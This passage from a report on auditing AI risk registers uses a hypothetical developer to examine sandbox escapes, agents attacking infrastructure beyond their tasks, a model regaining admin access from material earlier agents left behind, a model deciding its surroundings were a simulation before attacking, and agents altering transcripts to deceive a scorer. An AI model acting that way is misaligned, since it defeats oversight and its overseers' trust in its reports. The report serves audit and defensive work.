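Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area where they found few open problems may be one that researchers understand poorly. Registers have the same weakness. If Larch lists 30 risks from outside hackers and only one from agents cooperating with each other, the second number may be low because nobody has looked for more. The review leaves out recording, reporting and monitoring to keep its scope manageable, so it offers little guidance on keeping a register.

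An auditor can still test whether the register includes what staff already know. Suppose Larch's auditors collect 40 reports of odd behaviour by agents from incident tickets and team messages. At OpenAI, the team's observation in late May would have counted as such a report. If the auditors find matching register entries for 37 of the 40, they should state beside that figure that it covers only the problems they traced and doesn't show that the register lists every serious risk.

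### Likelihoods without a track record

A likelihood score of 1 on Larch's grid means a chance of 20 per cent or less. Nobody has enough experience of agents escaping from tests to support such a figure, but Anthropic's search provides a rough comparison. It found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by Willison (2026). Counting incidents rather than runs, the rate was about one in 47,000.

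Larch ran 84,000 tests in the three environments where the auditors couldn't confirm isolation. At Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one incident in those tests would be about 83 per cent, which scores 5 on the grid. The absence of logged escapes in the 60,000 runs with a known route out doesn't establish that Larch's rate is lower, because even at Anthropic's rate there would be about a 28 per cent chance of seeing none in that many runs.

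Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate with any precision, and Larch's models and tasks differ from Anthropic's. The tasks matter a great deal, because Larch could make escapes much more likely just by adding harder ones, with every control unchanged. Before the July attack, 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

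The auditors therefore can't replace Larch's score with a correct one, but they can report that it has no adequate basis, give the number of runs and known incidents, and show how the score changes with the assumed rate. Ratings in words are harder to test. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. Unless the company attaches a range of probabilities to those words, an auditor can check only whether it recorded its reasons for the change and whether the right person approved the change.

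### Safeguards whose effect is hard to measure

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the Forum's members check that safeguards reduce risk as intended. It calls this a mitigation effectiveness assessment. Developers test safeguards one at a time to find weak ones, and together to find failures that occur even when each one works correctly alone. The testers may be company staff, people hired to attack the safeguards, outside researchers, or members of the public rewarded for each flaw they find.

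Larch's auditors need both kinds of test. When they tested the monitor alone, they learned that it flagged 87 per cent of attempts, but they had to compare it with the isolation results to learn that it was missing from two of the three doubtful environments.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the limits of some safeguards. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but a user can supply the missing knowledge later. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this. An auditor who confirms that a developer did the training may still have little idea how much protection remains. If anyone can download the model's weights, the auditor should ask for results from tests run after an attempt to retrain it.

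The forum's report doesn't cover organisational security, governance or safety culture, so it gives no method for testing Larch's third mitigation, the authority to stop a run. Ordinary audit methods work well for this mitigation, because alert logs and paging records show what engineers did and when.

A large relative improvement can also hide a substantial risk. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If a model without these additions did this in 1 run in 100, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 24 cases in Larch's 240,000 runs. An auditor should ask for the rates before and after the reduction, and the number of runs behind each.

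Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or so recent that no test for them exists, and that its automated tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. For such failures, the auditors can report that the safeguard was switched on, how much of the model's use it covered, and which attacks it resisted. At Larch, the coverage figure of 85 per cent is more reliable than the detection figure of 87 per cent, because it comes from counting runs rather than from invented attempts.

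### Ratings that expire with the next model

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Even a completely accurate register entry for Mythos 5 would not have covered the new model.

Material left behind during one model's tests can also make a later model's tests more dangerous. On 19 July, a second internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, according to OpenAI. Testing the second model in a clean environment would not have revealed this risk. When a developer changes models, the auditor should therefore check that the developer has removed what the old models left behind.

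When Larch finishes its next model in June, some of the audit results will last longer than others:

| Result from the audit | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Engineers' authority to stop a run | Still useful, if the rules and staff are the same |
| List of environments | Still useful, if Larch rechecks it against bills and contracts |
| Isolation of nine environments | Doubtful, since a better hacker may find a way out |
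| Monitor flags 87 per cent of attempts | Lapses until the specialists repeat the test |

The auditors should therefore spend most of the short check before the June release on the last two rows. If Larch releases the model before they finish, the auditors can still report their findings on the old version and state that nobody has tested the new one. The register should then show the higher, pre-mitigation likelihood, because the evidence for lowering it came from a different model.

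### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike a guidance computer on a vibration table, a language model may infer that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, or take risks that it would otherwise avoid. According to Anthropic's account, as quoted by the Office of Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 recognised in one incident that its next step would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were a simulation. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking task that the model can't solve within the rules.

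Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Those in the Hugging Face attack believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another in some places, though only on a small scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list of cases, records none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case it lists. The altered transcripts make that conclusion less reliable. An auditor should compare transcripts with network logs that the agents can't write to, and record any mismatch as a finding.

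Developers are working on more realistic tests. Anthropic's "realism win rate" measures how easily test transcripts can be told apart from real use. Larch's auditors could apply the same idea by showing the model 100 pairs of tasks, each with one staged and one real, and asking which task in each pair is staged. If it picks correctly about half the time, it is probably guessing, though it might be giving wrong answers on purpose. If it picks correctly 85 times, a good result in the staged tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave in real ones.

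Isolation and the power to stop a run don't depend on the model behaving well, so the auditors can test them however the model behaves. For mitigations that do depend on the model's behaviour, they can report how it behaved, in which tests, and how often it recognised that it was being tested. If Larch's model refused to attack outside systems in all 200 staged tasks but identified 170 of them as staged, the report should give both numbers in the same sentence.
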